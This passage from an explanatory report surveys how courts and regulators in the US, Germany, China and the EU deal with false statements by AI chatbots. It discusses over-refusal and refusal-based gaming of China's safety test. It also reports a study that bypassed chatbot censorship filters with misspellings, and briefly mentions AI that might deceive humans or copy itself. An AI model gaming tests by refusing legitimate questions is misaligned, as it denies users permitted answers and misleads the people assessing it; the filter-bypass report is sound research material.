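Finally, Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. Riehl, who had read the answer, had not believed it.

### The suits against Google

James Keene once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, and Apple TV made a series about it. In May 2025, people who searched Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" allegedly saw AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries shown with the search results, stating that Keene himself was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain this claim. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

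On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of a federal court in Illinois let Keene's suit proceed over three of the four statements Keene had listed. The fourth was that Keene had a conviction for drug trafficking. Keene had in fact pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997.

Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Durkin thought the two situations were different. Riehl had asked a chatbot to produce something and received many signs that the result was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google, Durkin said, wants "factual information, not AI work product", as quoted in Reason. Google also argued that readers could check the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin thought the link made the falsehood more convincing, because readers would take it as a sign that the summary reports what the source contains. Google says that a disclaimer appears with every overview, while Keene says his lawyer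 ran test searches and saw none. Durkin left that dispute for later.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, brought the Delaware suit over 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. The statements include claims that he committed sexual assault, has a criminal record, and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google does not contend that any of the statements is true.

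On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the suit. At that stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's account of the facts and asks only whether he could possibly win, not whether he probably will. Google had assumed, for its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can.

| Issue | Why the complaint survived | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone else see the statements? | Starbuck says two people asked him about such claims, and that Google's AI put the number of users who had received falsehoods about him at 2,843,917 | Who the readers were and which statements they saw |
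| Did disclaimers stop people believing them? | The complaint mentions no disclaimer, and Google's motion did not establish what users saw | What the disclaimers said and who saw them |
| Did Google act with actual malice? | Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the letters may have warned the right people | What the letters contained and whether those people knew of them |
| Did Starbuck suffer harm? | He describes fear and distress, which is enough at this stage | Whether he can prove it |

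Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant fabrication. The objection is fair for the figure of 2.8 million users, which is probably also a hallucination because a chatbot normally has no access to records of what it has told other people. The same goes for the AI's alleged admission that Google had engineered it to be biased against people like Starbuck. Judge Adams let both claims stand because the court could not assume, before seeing any evidence, that the AI had been wrong.

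The next stage is discovery, in which each side has to hand over relevant documents. These documents could show which employees knew about the errors and what they could have done. The EPA's hearings on exhaust limits similarly brought out carmakers' test results. But companies often settle before such evidence becomes public.

Even with those documents, actual malice will be hard to prove. Adams explains that a plaintiff suing an organisation must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with it. At a newspaper, that might be the reporter or editor. No Google employee writes an AI Overview or reads it before it appears, so the most promising way to show knowledge is to point to earlier complaints. Starbuck relies on his letters and earlier posts on X, and Keene relies on his complaints. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports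 that Keene must also prove actual malice.

This pressures a provider only after someone complains, and mainly to correct statements about that person. The provider has little reason to prevent errors about people who have not noticed them. Holmen found out what ChatGPT would say about him only because he asked.

A suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may be a better test of negligence. Unlike Walters, the company claims to have lost business. It says customers cancelled contracts because a Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company may need to prove only that Google was careless.

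Suits over physical harm can avoid some of these obstacles by treating the chatbot as a defective product. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI, alleging among other things that its chatbots had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, including those about the product's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether false claims of expertise could make a chatbot defective.

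### The Munich judgment

The most detailed German ruling is LG München I (2026), which one of Munich's regional courts issued on 28 May 2026. The claimants were a publishing house and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When users typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, an AI Overview answered the suggested search with "Yes". According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanded money they had already paid, changed names to avoid being traced and had links to certain other companies.

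The publishers had no connection with those companies. The first source the overview cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview appeared on 10 February. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

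The court had to decide whose statements these were. Under German law, a search engine that merely helps people find other people's pages generally has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court reasoned in 2018 that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages and cannot reasonably check them all, and that the internet would be almost unusable without search engines. This protection does not extend to someone who makes a damaging statement directly.

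LG München I put Google in the second position. The overview used its own wording and structure, with a summary, a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. More importantly, it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court also thought that people did not need AI Overviews to use the internet, since ordinary links already make it searchable. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

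The court added that treating Google as a mere search engine would leave victims without protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. And if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a falsehood that took some work to recognise.

Google also argued that the links showed readers where the information came from, and that people know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made sense by itself, and the court observed that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

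The court also noted that the overview gave no hint that it might be unreliable, which leaves Google some room to argue that a prominent warning would change the result. A warning would probably not be enough, because the court's main point was that the reader's opportunity to disprove a false statement does not excuse it. The Walters ruling took almost the opposite approach.

### How much checking is enough?

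The court thought Google could at least compare an overview with the pages it was based on, if necessary by automated means. It did not decide whether the duty to check begins only when someone complains, because these publishers had complained. Google then had to check the text even if the violation was not obvious, but it did not.

A program could reduce hallucinations by checking each claim in a draft overview against the linked pages and removing any claim for which it finds no support. It would have had a good chance of catching the invented connection between the publishers and the other companies. If Google ran it on every overview, it would also protect people who never complain.

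A program that compares AI summaries with their sources would not catch everything the court prohibited. Google argued that some accusations, such as unanswered letters and unjustified payment demands, came from customer reviews. The program might have approved these because they had a source. The court still held Google responsible because it had turned the reviews into its own statements and could not show that they were true. For seriously damaging claims of fact, German law puts the burden of proof on the speaker. To be safe, Google would have to judge whether a source is reliable, which is much harder than checking whether a summary matches it. Google might instead remove seriously damaging claims, including true ones.

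The court refused to prohibit a milder claim, that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector. The claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not.

Some of the accusations counted as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than statements of fact. But the court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had produced the opinions, so they did not express any person's conviction, and because they were based on false facts.

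The judgment is an interim injunction that forbids eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. Google did not have to pay a fine or damages, but it risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach. This kind of injunction does not require fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been negligent. Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

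The injunction works like a narrow performance standard that allows no false statements about a short list of subjects. Google could comply by improving its overviews generally, but it would be cheaper to stop showing them for searches that include the publishers' names. One or two such orders probably won't make a general check worthwhile, but a large number might.

In September 2025, a Hamburg court prohibited xAI from letting its chatbot Grok repeat a false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. Grok had posted the statement from its own X account, and the court treated it as xAI's statement. The same month, a Frankfurt court rejected a doctors' association's complaint, brought under competition law, about a Google AI Overview on penis enlargement surgery. The court did not consider the overview false when read as a whole, but it accepted that a false one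 could unlawfully harm businesses that depend on Google for visitors.

### Should the provider or the operator pay?

Google and xAI make the models they use, so those courts did not have to decide whether the provider or the operator was liable. A court in Hamm ruled against an operator, a medical practice. A Canadian tribunal had done the same in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages.

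This is convenient for victims, who know which business they dealt with but may not know whose model it uses. It is less clear whether it makes AI models more truthful. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines the choice with a theoretical model.

In their model, an expert such as a doctor considers a risky step, such as an operation. The step benefits the expert if conditions are good, but if they are bad, it harms the patient by more than the expert gains. The expert can buy advice from an AI system. With some probability, called its reliability, the system gives correct advice. Otherwise it hallucinates, and its advice is right half the time. A system with 50% reliability is therefore right 75% of the time.

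The expert can pay to check the advice, which reveals some but not all hallucinations. The provider can pay to make the system more reliable. The crucial assumption is that the expert cannot see how much the provider has invested.

If the operator (here the expert) is liable, it has the right incentive to check because it bears the full cost of a mistake. But the provider invests nothing in reliability, because customers cannot see an improvement and so will not pay more for it, and the provider does not pay for the harm. If the provider is liable, it invests in reliability, but the operator may stop checking because someone else will pay for the harm.

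In the paper's illustration, the risky step is worth 4 to the expert, and conditions are bad 30% of the time. A mistake does 20 of harm to the patient and 4 to the expert's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Solving the paper's equations with these values and its assumed cost of improving the system gives the results below. The last column is the joint benefit to the provider and operator after paying for any harm.

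| Initial reliability | Who is liable | What they do | Chance of harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | Operator checks, provider invests nothing | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Provider | Nobody checks, provider raises reliability to 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 90% | Operator | Nobody checks, provider invests nothing | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Provider | Nobody checks, provider raises reliability to 98% | 0.3% | 2.60 |

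The operator's checks are worth more than the provider's investment when the system is mediocre. If the system is already good, making the operator liable achieves little, because it still would not bother to check. With these numbers, provider liability becomes the better rule at an initial reliability of about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude more generally that operator liability can be better only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and that provider liability becomes better once the technology is good enough.

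Better checking by the operator can also make the system itself less reliable, because a liable provider then saves less in damages by improving it and so invests less. In the illustration, an extra percentage point of reliability reduces the chance of harm by 0.15 percentage points if nobody checks, but by only 0.03 points if the operator already catches 80% of the errors.

One compromise is to make the provider liable only if the operator checked the advice. This encourages checking, and in the model, operator liability is then best in fewer cases. But some operators would check only to shift liability to the provider. A court would also need proof that the operator checked and, in some cases, of what they found.

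The experts in the paper's model can read an AI's advice before acting on it, as a doctor can before operating, but when a business's chatbot answers customers directly, nobody at the business reads each answer first. A medical practice, for example, can test its chatbot before launch, give it correct information about its services and limit what it discusses. After that, preventing most errors is up to the provider. The case for operator liability is therefore weaker than in the model, except for errors about the practice itself, which its staff could easily find.

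A court could still let the patient sue the practice and let the practice recover the money from the provider. The patient would have an accessible defendant, and the provider would have a reason to improve the model. This works only if the provider's contract does not exclude such claims, and a small practice has little power to negotiate the terms.

The result changes completely if customers can observe reliability, because the operator will then pay more for a better system. De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability then leads to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. This fits Galasso and Luo's finding about doctors' liability and device patents, because doctors can often learn which device is safer. A business choosing a chatbot may have only the provider's description to go on, so publishing trustworthy error rates could make operator liability much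 more useful.

The model assumes that there is one provider and that every victim receives full compensation. If only one victim in four made a claim, a liable provider in the first example would raise reliability from 50% to 53% rather than 63%. On the other hand, the model omits competition and repeat customers. A provider that loses business when its chatbot embarrasses an airline has some reason to improve the chatbot even if the airline pays the damages.

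Providers can also accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft has promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the provider to investing more. A similar promise for false statements would give customers some evidence of the provider's confidence in its model, though it would be expensive if that confidence were misplaced.

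### What companies changed after complaints

OpenAI's most visible response was to block names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it would have named certain people. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had actually reported. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having been accused of sexual harassment.

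A filter like this stops the falsehood, which is what the person complaining wants most. But it doesn't make the model more truthful, and it also blocks correct answers about Hood and anyone who shares his name.

In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of small models for software developers, had invented a rape accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could ask it questions, but kept it available to developers. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a source of factual answers for consumers. The removal may have been sensible because it probably reduced the number of people who would mistake Gemma's output for fact, but it did not change Gemma's error rate.

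The Munich publishers got a better result. Later overviews included an explicit warning not to confuse their business with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This replaced a falsehood with useful information, making the answer to that search more truthful. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that the injunction was no longer necessary. LG München I disagreed, because overviews vary and Google could not rule out that the old accusations would return. Google had also not promised to pay a penalty if they did.

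Settlements have produced even less evidence of technical improvement. Before suing Google, Starbuck had sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. That may have improved Meta's chatbot, but a private settlement does not require the company to publish an error rate, and it does not bind competitors. According to Starbuck's complaint against Google, Google's AI made the same claim four times in the month Meta settled.

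Keene's experience suggests that even when a single falsehood is corrected, the correction may not last. One of the overviews he originally sued over placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina, serving life without parole. He had complained to Google about it in the summer of 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that his amended complaint alleges an overview repeated the statement on 15 June 2026, and that others still got his criminal history wrong in late September. Google had not answered those allegations by mid-October. The original overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not support it, so checking it against its sources, as the Munich court described, would probably have caught the error before anyone had to complain.

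## China: a dropped duty of truth and a numerical pass mark for safety

In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed requiring everything a generative AI service produced to be true. Three months later the government replaced this with a duty to take measures that improve accuracy. China now also has a national standard under which at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks. Only a few of those risks involve false statements, so a model can pass while getting many facts wrong.

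### A zero error rate, for three months

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), as translated in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, required that generated content "shall be true and accurate". Read literally, this set the maximum error rate at zero, which no language model could meet without refusing every question.

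The government issued the final version on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft with the text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability |
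| Training data | Provider must ensure that it is true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more so |
| False information | Forbidden | Forbidden if "fake and harmful" |
| Correcting the model | Retrain within three months if any output breaks the rules | Retrain if output is illegal, with no deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) in serious cases that other laws do not cover | None of its own, though penalties under other laws still apply |

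Under the draft, a user who reported an ordinary hallucination could have forced the provider to retrain its model, but the final text requires retraining only for illegal content.

Critics had called the draft vague and impossible to comply with. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, complained that it did not define "true and accurate". A later Carnegie Endowment (2023) paper called the requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, by Sun and Zeng, reports that Chinese companies and lawyers doubted that anyone could guarantee the accuracy of training data, because developers take much of it from the open internet and generate some of it artificially. Seven Chinese scholars wanted to limit security assessments to services that could sway public opinion, and the final text did so.

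A second article by Sun and Zeng, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attributes several of the changes to feedback from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The evidence is circumstantial, mainly public statements that match the later changes. Another likely reason is that six more government bodies, including ministries whose job is to promote the industry, joined the CAC in issuing the final text. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes 2022 to early 2025 as a period when China loosened restrictions on technology to help its economy.

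The government was right to give up on a zero error rate, but it dropped any requirement for a measured level of accuracy. It could have allowed a higher error rate at first and lowered it over time, much as the EPA set interim exhaust limits when the original ones proved too ambitious.

### What counts as an effective measure

The remaining rule is a process duty, and a court in Hangzhou has explained that it demands little. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it still said that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After he showed it the university's own admissions information, it acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

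Liang did sue, for 9,999 yuan, and lost in December 2025. The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the provider, and that the provider was liable only if it had been at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the court read the 2023 rule as requiring providers to make an effort to be accurate, but not to guarantee accuracy. A provider must warn users conspicuously and use standard industry techniques to make its service about as reliable as the market average. Services in fields such as healthcare have to do more.

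This provider had displayed warnings and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. Liang also had no evidence of any loss. Cheng Xiao, a professor at Tsinghua University, commented in a report on the case by the legal newspaper 浙江法治报, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), that providers must prevent illegal content but need only use reasonable methods to ensure accuracy.

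The ruling puts some pressure on providers that are worse than average and almost none on the rest. It is also more lenient than *The T.J. Hooper*, where following industry custom did not protect the tug owners. A judge of the Hangzhou court defended this leniency by arguing that strict liability could slow a young technology.

The court also gave the provider credit for completing the government's filing procedure for its model, but the tests that providers run for that procedure measure accuracy very poorly.

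### How the 90% test works

Under the 2023 rule, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. National standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, supports this process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to contain none of the 31 risks. This threshold applies to the answers before any filter changes them. The provider prepares the test questions and should update them at least once a month.

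| Test | Minimum number of questions prepared | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Safe content, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

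For accuracy, the standard requires only "technical measures" that reduce errors and bring answers closer to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". An assessor checks that these measures exist by reading the provider's technical documents, and the standard does not require anyone to count how many answers are false.

The test in the last row of the table prevents a model from passing by refusing every question. Such a model would easily pass the first three tests, because a refusal contains almost none of the listed risks, but the fourth allows at most 15 refusals in a sample of 300. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. An overcautious model is especially likely to refuse these questions because they are close to the forbidden topics.

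An accuracy threshold would need a similar limit, since a model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. The Chinese version has two weaknesses that a regulator should not copy. First, the standard does not define a refusal, so a vague or evasive reply may count as an answer. Second, the required subjects leave out much of what people ask chatbots about. A provider could block every question about private individuals, as OpenAI did for a few names, without doing worse on the test.

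### A recommended standard that companies can hardly ignore

The percentages come from an earlier technical document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) has the same 90%, 95% and 5% limits and almost the same wording on accuracy.

The 2025 standard keeps the 90% requirement in its main text but moves the refusal limits to an appendix marked "for reference". It also moves the list of 31 risks, which was a binding part of the 2024 document, to a reference appendix, although the 90% requirement still depends on that list. It drops a rule that providers building on another company's model must choose one already filed with the authorities, and a paragraph on the need for caution about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself.

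The standard is officially a recommendation. But in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the 2024 draft, Bit Wise expected that it might become binding in practice. Companies test their own models and submit their test questions, their list of blocked keywords and their rules for labelling training data. The authorities then test the model before the public can use it. A company that fails cannot launch, a much stronger penalty than the small fine in the 2023 draft.

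Local regulators often want better results than the standard requires. NetEase, a technology company that sells help with compliance, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%.

The 90% requirement probably did not force companies to develop better technology. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud company and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and they had little reason to support a requirement they could not meet. Sun and Zeng also cite a report that eleven companies had received approval by September 2023, before the government published either document.

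### Which of the 31 risks are about truth?

The standard sorts the risks into five groups. It sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk, which gives a rough idea of its priorities.

| Group | Number of risks | Risks that involve false statements | Minimum questions for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | False and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | None | 450 |
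| Commercial violations | 5 | None directly | 100 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Damage to someone's reputation; damage to someone's honour | 140 |
| Failing the needs of higher-risk services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy | 40 |

The other risks mostly concern content that is forbidden whether or not it is true. They include inciting separatism, harming the national image, promoting violence, discriminating by age, revealing trade secrets and invading privacy.

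Four of the 31 risks therefore involve false statements, but they are defined narrowly. False information counts only if it is also harmful, and gross inaccuracy counts only for services with higher safety requirements, such as those that give medical or financial information. A false murder accusation like the one against Holmen would count as damage to his reputation, but a chatbot's claim about a university campus that doesn't exist would probably fall under none of the 31 risks.

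The four risks need at least 50, 20, 20 and 20 questions, or 110 in total. If a provider prepares exactly 2,000 questions and uses the minimum for these four risks, a model that fails all 110 and passes the rest would score 94.5%, which is above the pass mark. A real model would probably not fail in exactly this pattern, but the calculation shows how little the score depends on false statements.

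Political compliance can also make a model less truthful. The list makes no exception for accurate statements that harm the national image. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots repeated official rhetoric word for word when asked in Chinese about the legitimacy of one-party rule or the current leadership. Even the clause on accuracy refers to "mainstream perception", which is a poor guide to the truth where the government censors other views.

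### Guessing, coaching and keywords

An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the official review the first time for unclear reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to NBC Chicago. An unpredictable test is harder to game than the public driving sequence that Volkswagen's software recognised, but a company that does not know why it failed may make its model avoid more subjects.

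Some AI companies now pay specialised agencies to prepare them for a 2,000-question ideological test, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Ben's Bites' *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*. This coaching could make models safer in general, or it could teach them the expected answers to likely questions. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argued that companies can use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators.

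Companies also have to compile thousands of sensitive keywords, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. The standard's appendix recommends at least 10,000, updated weekly. The keywords only need to cover the political and discrimination risks. A keyword list can catch a banned slogan but almost no ordinary factual errors, because a wrong date looks just like a correct one.

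### Better models or more filters?

The best technical evidence on compliance comes from *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a 2026 security conference paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues. In March 2025 they put 80 potentially sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, asking each question five times in English, five in simplified Chinese and five in traditional Chinese. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers, so they could see answers that a service sent and then hid from the user.

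All five services used filters outside the model. Some filters stopped the question before it reached the model, and others interrupted the answer or replaced it afterwards. Three services also blocked some questions after searching the web. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the filter then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

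Ablove and colleagues also got past the input and output filters for every blocked question with simple changes, such as misspelling a sensitive name or asking the model to use a substitute for it. On these questions, the companies had hidden the content, but the models could still produce it.

The study looked only at filters outside the model, so it would not have detected a model that had learned during training to give the official answer. Doubao's filter may have blocked little because it was lenient or because the model needed less filtering. The researchers also chose questions likely to trigger censorship. They ran their tests before the 2025 standard took effect, although the 2024 document already had the same pass mark.

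The 90% test should encourage companies to change the model itself. Because it measures output before filtering, a company that tests honestly cannot pass by adding an output filter. It has to remove forbidden material from the training data or train the model to avoid it. But a model that passes may still produce forbidden content in one of every ten test answers, and the law holds the provider responsible for illegal content. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities removed nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month period. Providers therefore have good reason to add filters even after their models pass, and the standard also requires software that screens what users type.

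Companies may also prefer filters because they interfere less with training. A 2024 Alibaba article quoted by Bit Wise called for regulators to relax their control of training data and rely more on restrictions on outputs.

The rules have probably led developers to change training and add filters, mostly to suppress forbidden content. Chinese models may also have become more accurate since 2023, but competition would have encouraged that anyway. The standard's tests do not measure the error rate on ordinary factual questions, so their results cannot show whether regulation contributed.

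## The European Union: declared accuracy, correct personal data and defective software

The EU has not limited how often a chatbot may be wrong. Its AI Act requires some AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, and its data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be correct. From 9 December 2026, its new Product Liability Directive makes software companies pay for certain kinds of harm. No regulator or court appears to have used any of these laws to rule that a chatbot states too many falsehoods.

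### The accuracy that providers declare

The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life, and their instructions must declare that level and the metric used to measure it (European Commission, *Article 15*).

A system is high-risk if it has a safety role in a regulated product, such as a lift, or if its provider intends it for a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or helping judges research the law. A research tool for judges is therefore high-risk, while the same tool sold only to law firms generally isn't. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk either, because its provider doesn't intend it for any listed use.

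The provider initially decides what level of accuracy is appropriate. The Act gives no number, and *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage in the Act, only ties the level to the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". For most of the listed uses, the provider also certifies its own compliance. National authorities can later disagree and fine the provider up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company).

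Like the Hangzhou court's comparison with the market average, this standard puts little pressure on the leading company, so Article 15 is not a technology-forcing rule.

The duty to declare a level may be more useful, because De Chiara and colleagues found that operator liability works well once operators can see how reliable a system is. But Article 15 lets the provider choose the measure. In the earlier test example, the maker of Model A would declare its 60% accuracy and the maker of Model B its 8% error rate, so a buyer could not compare the two figures.

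Technical standards could solve this by fixing one measure for each type of system. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards, including one on accuracy, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Even a finished standard may settle only how to measure accuracy, because Article 15 tells the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and does not mention minimum scores.

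So far the standards have mainly delayed the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the standards' late preparation as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 15 was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When a legal duty depends on an unfinished standard, a slow committee can postpone it, even unintentionally.

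Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) points out that the 2026 changes did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. But those duties do not require any particular level of accuracy. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, tell businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" (large-scale) risks and report serious incidents.

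### When only the adapter has to comply

If a small company adapts a general-purpose model into a research tool for judges, it must make the tool appropriately accurate, while the maker of the underlying model mostly has to provide documentation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a mild rule that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the final product worse.

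In their model, the maker first brings the technology to some level of safety. The adapter sees the result and raises the level further. Safety is a single number, which can stand for truthfulness here. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive:

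- maker's profit = its share × final safety − (maker's contribution)²
- adapter's profit = its share × final safety − (adapter's contribution)²

If the two companies split the revenue equally, each earns 0.5 for every unit of safety it adds. Each stops at 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as it earns, so the product's total safety is 0.50.

Suppose a regulator requires the adapter to deliver at least 0.49. The product is already better than that, but the maker can now contribute nothing and leave all the work to the adapter. The adapter will do it, because reaching 0.49 alone still leaves a tiny profit, whereas missing the minimum would leave it with nothing to sell. The maker loses 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The table shows the solutions to the equations with an equal split.

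| Minimum set by the regulator | Maker adds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38, adapter only | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49, adapter only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the maker, 1.00 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and the lowest of these does the most damage. A stricter minimum works. At 0.60, for example, the product reaches 0.60, although the adapter no longer makes a profit. Above 2.00, the maker would lose money, so both companies withdraw.

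Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires. In their version of the 0.49 example, the companies renegotiate the split once they know the rule, which leaves the maker with about 88% of the revenue and the adapter with no profit.

The last row of the table shows that both companies can gain from a rule that covers both. They would like to promise each other to invest more, but without a rule the adapter would do better by breaking its promise once the maker had invested more.

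Regulation can also backfire in a second version of the model, where the companies invest in performance as well as safety. When regulation covers only the adapter, the maker often puts all its effort into performance and leaves safety to the adapter.

How much this matters for the AI Act depends on the model's assumptions. These are that the regulator measures safety perfectly and enforces the minimum strictly, so gaming is impossible, that the adapter can make up for any shortfall, and that the rule covers every adapter the maker supplies.

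The last two are doubtful for language models. Filters and a document search may not make up for a poor model. The maker would then lose the sale, so it would have less reason to be careless. More importantly, large providers sell the same model all over the world, mostly for uses that Article 15 does not cover. OpenAI is unlikely to make its models less accurate because a few European companies have to check them for use by judges. The backfiring effect is therefore probably small. But the theoretical model gives a reason to doubt that a mild duty on adapters would lead the makers of the underlying models to improve them.

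### The right to correct personal data

The GDPR also applies to general chatbots, but only to what they state about living people, so the publishers who won in Munich could not have relied on it. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and whoever uses the data must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct mistakes without delay. The maximum fine is €20m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

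The privacy group noyb, based in Vienna, has brought two complaints against OpenAI under this rule. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong instead of declining to answer. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and that the company said it could not correct it. OpenAI could block certain prompts, such as his name, but this would also have blocked all other information about him.

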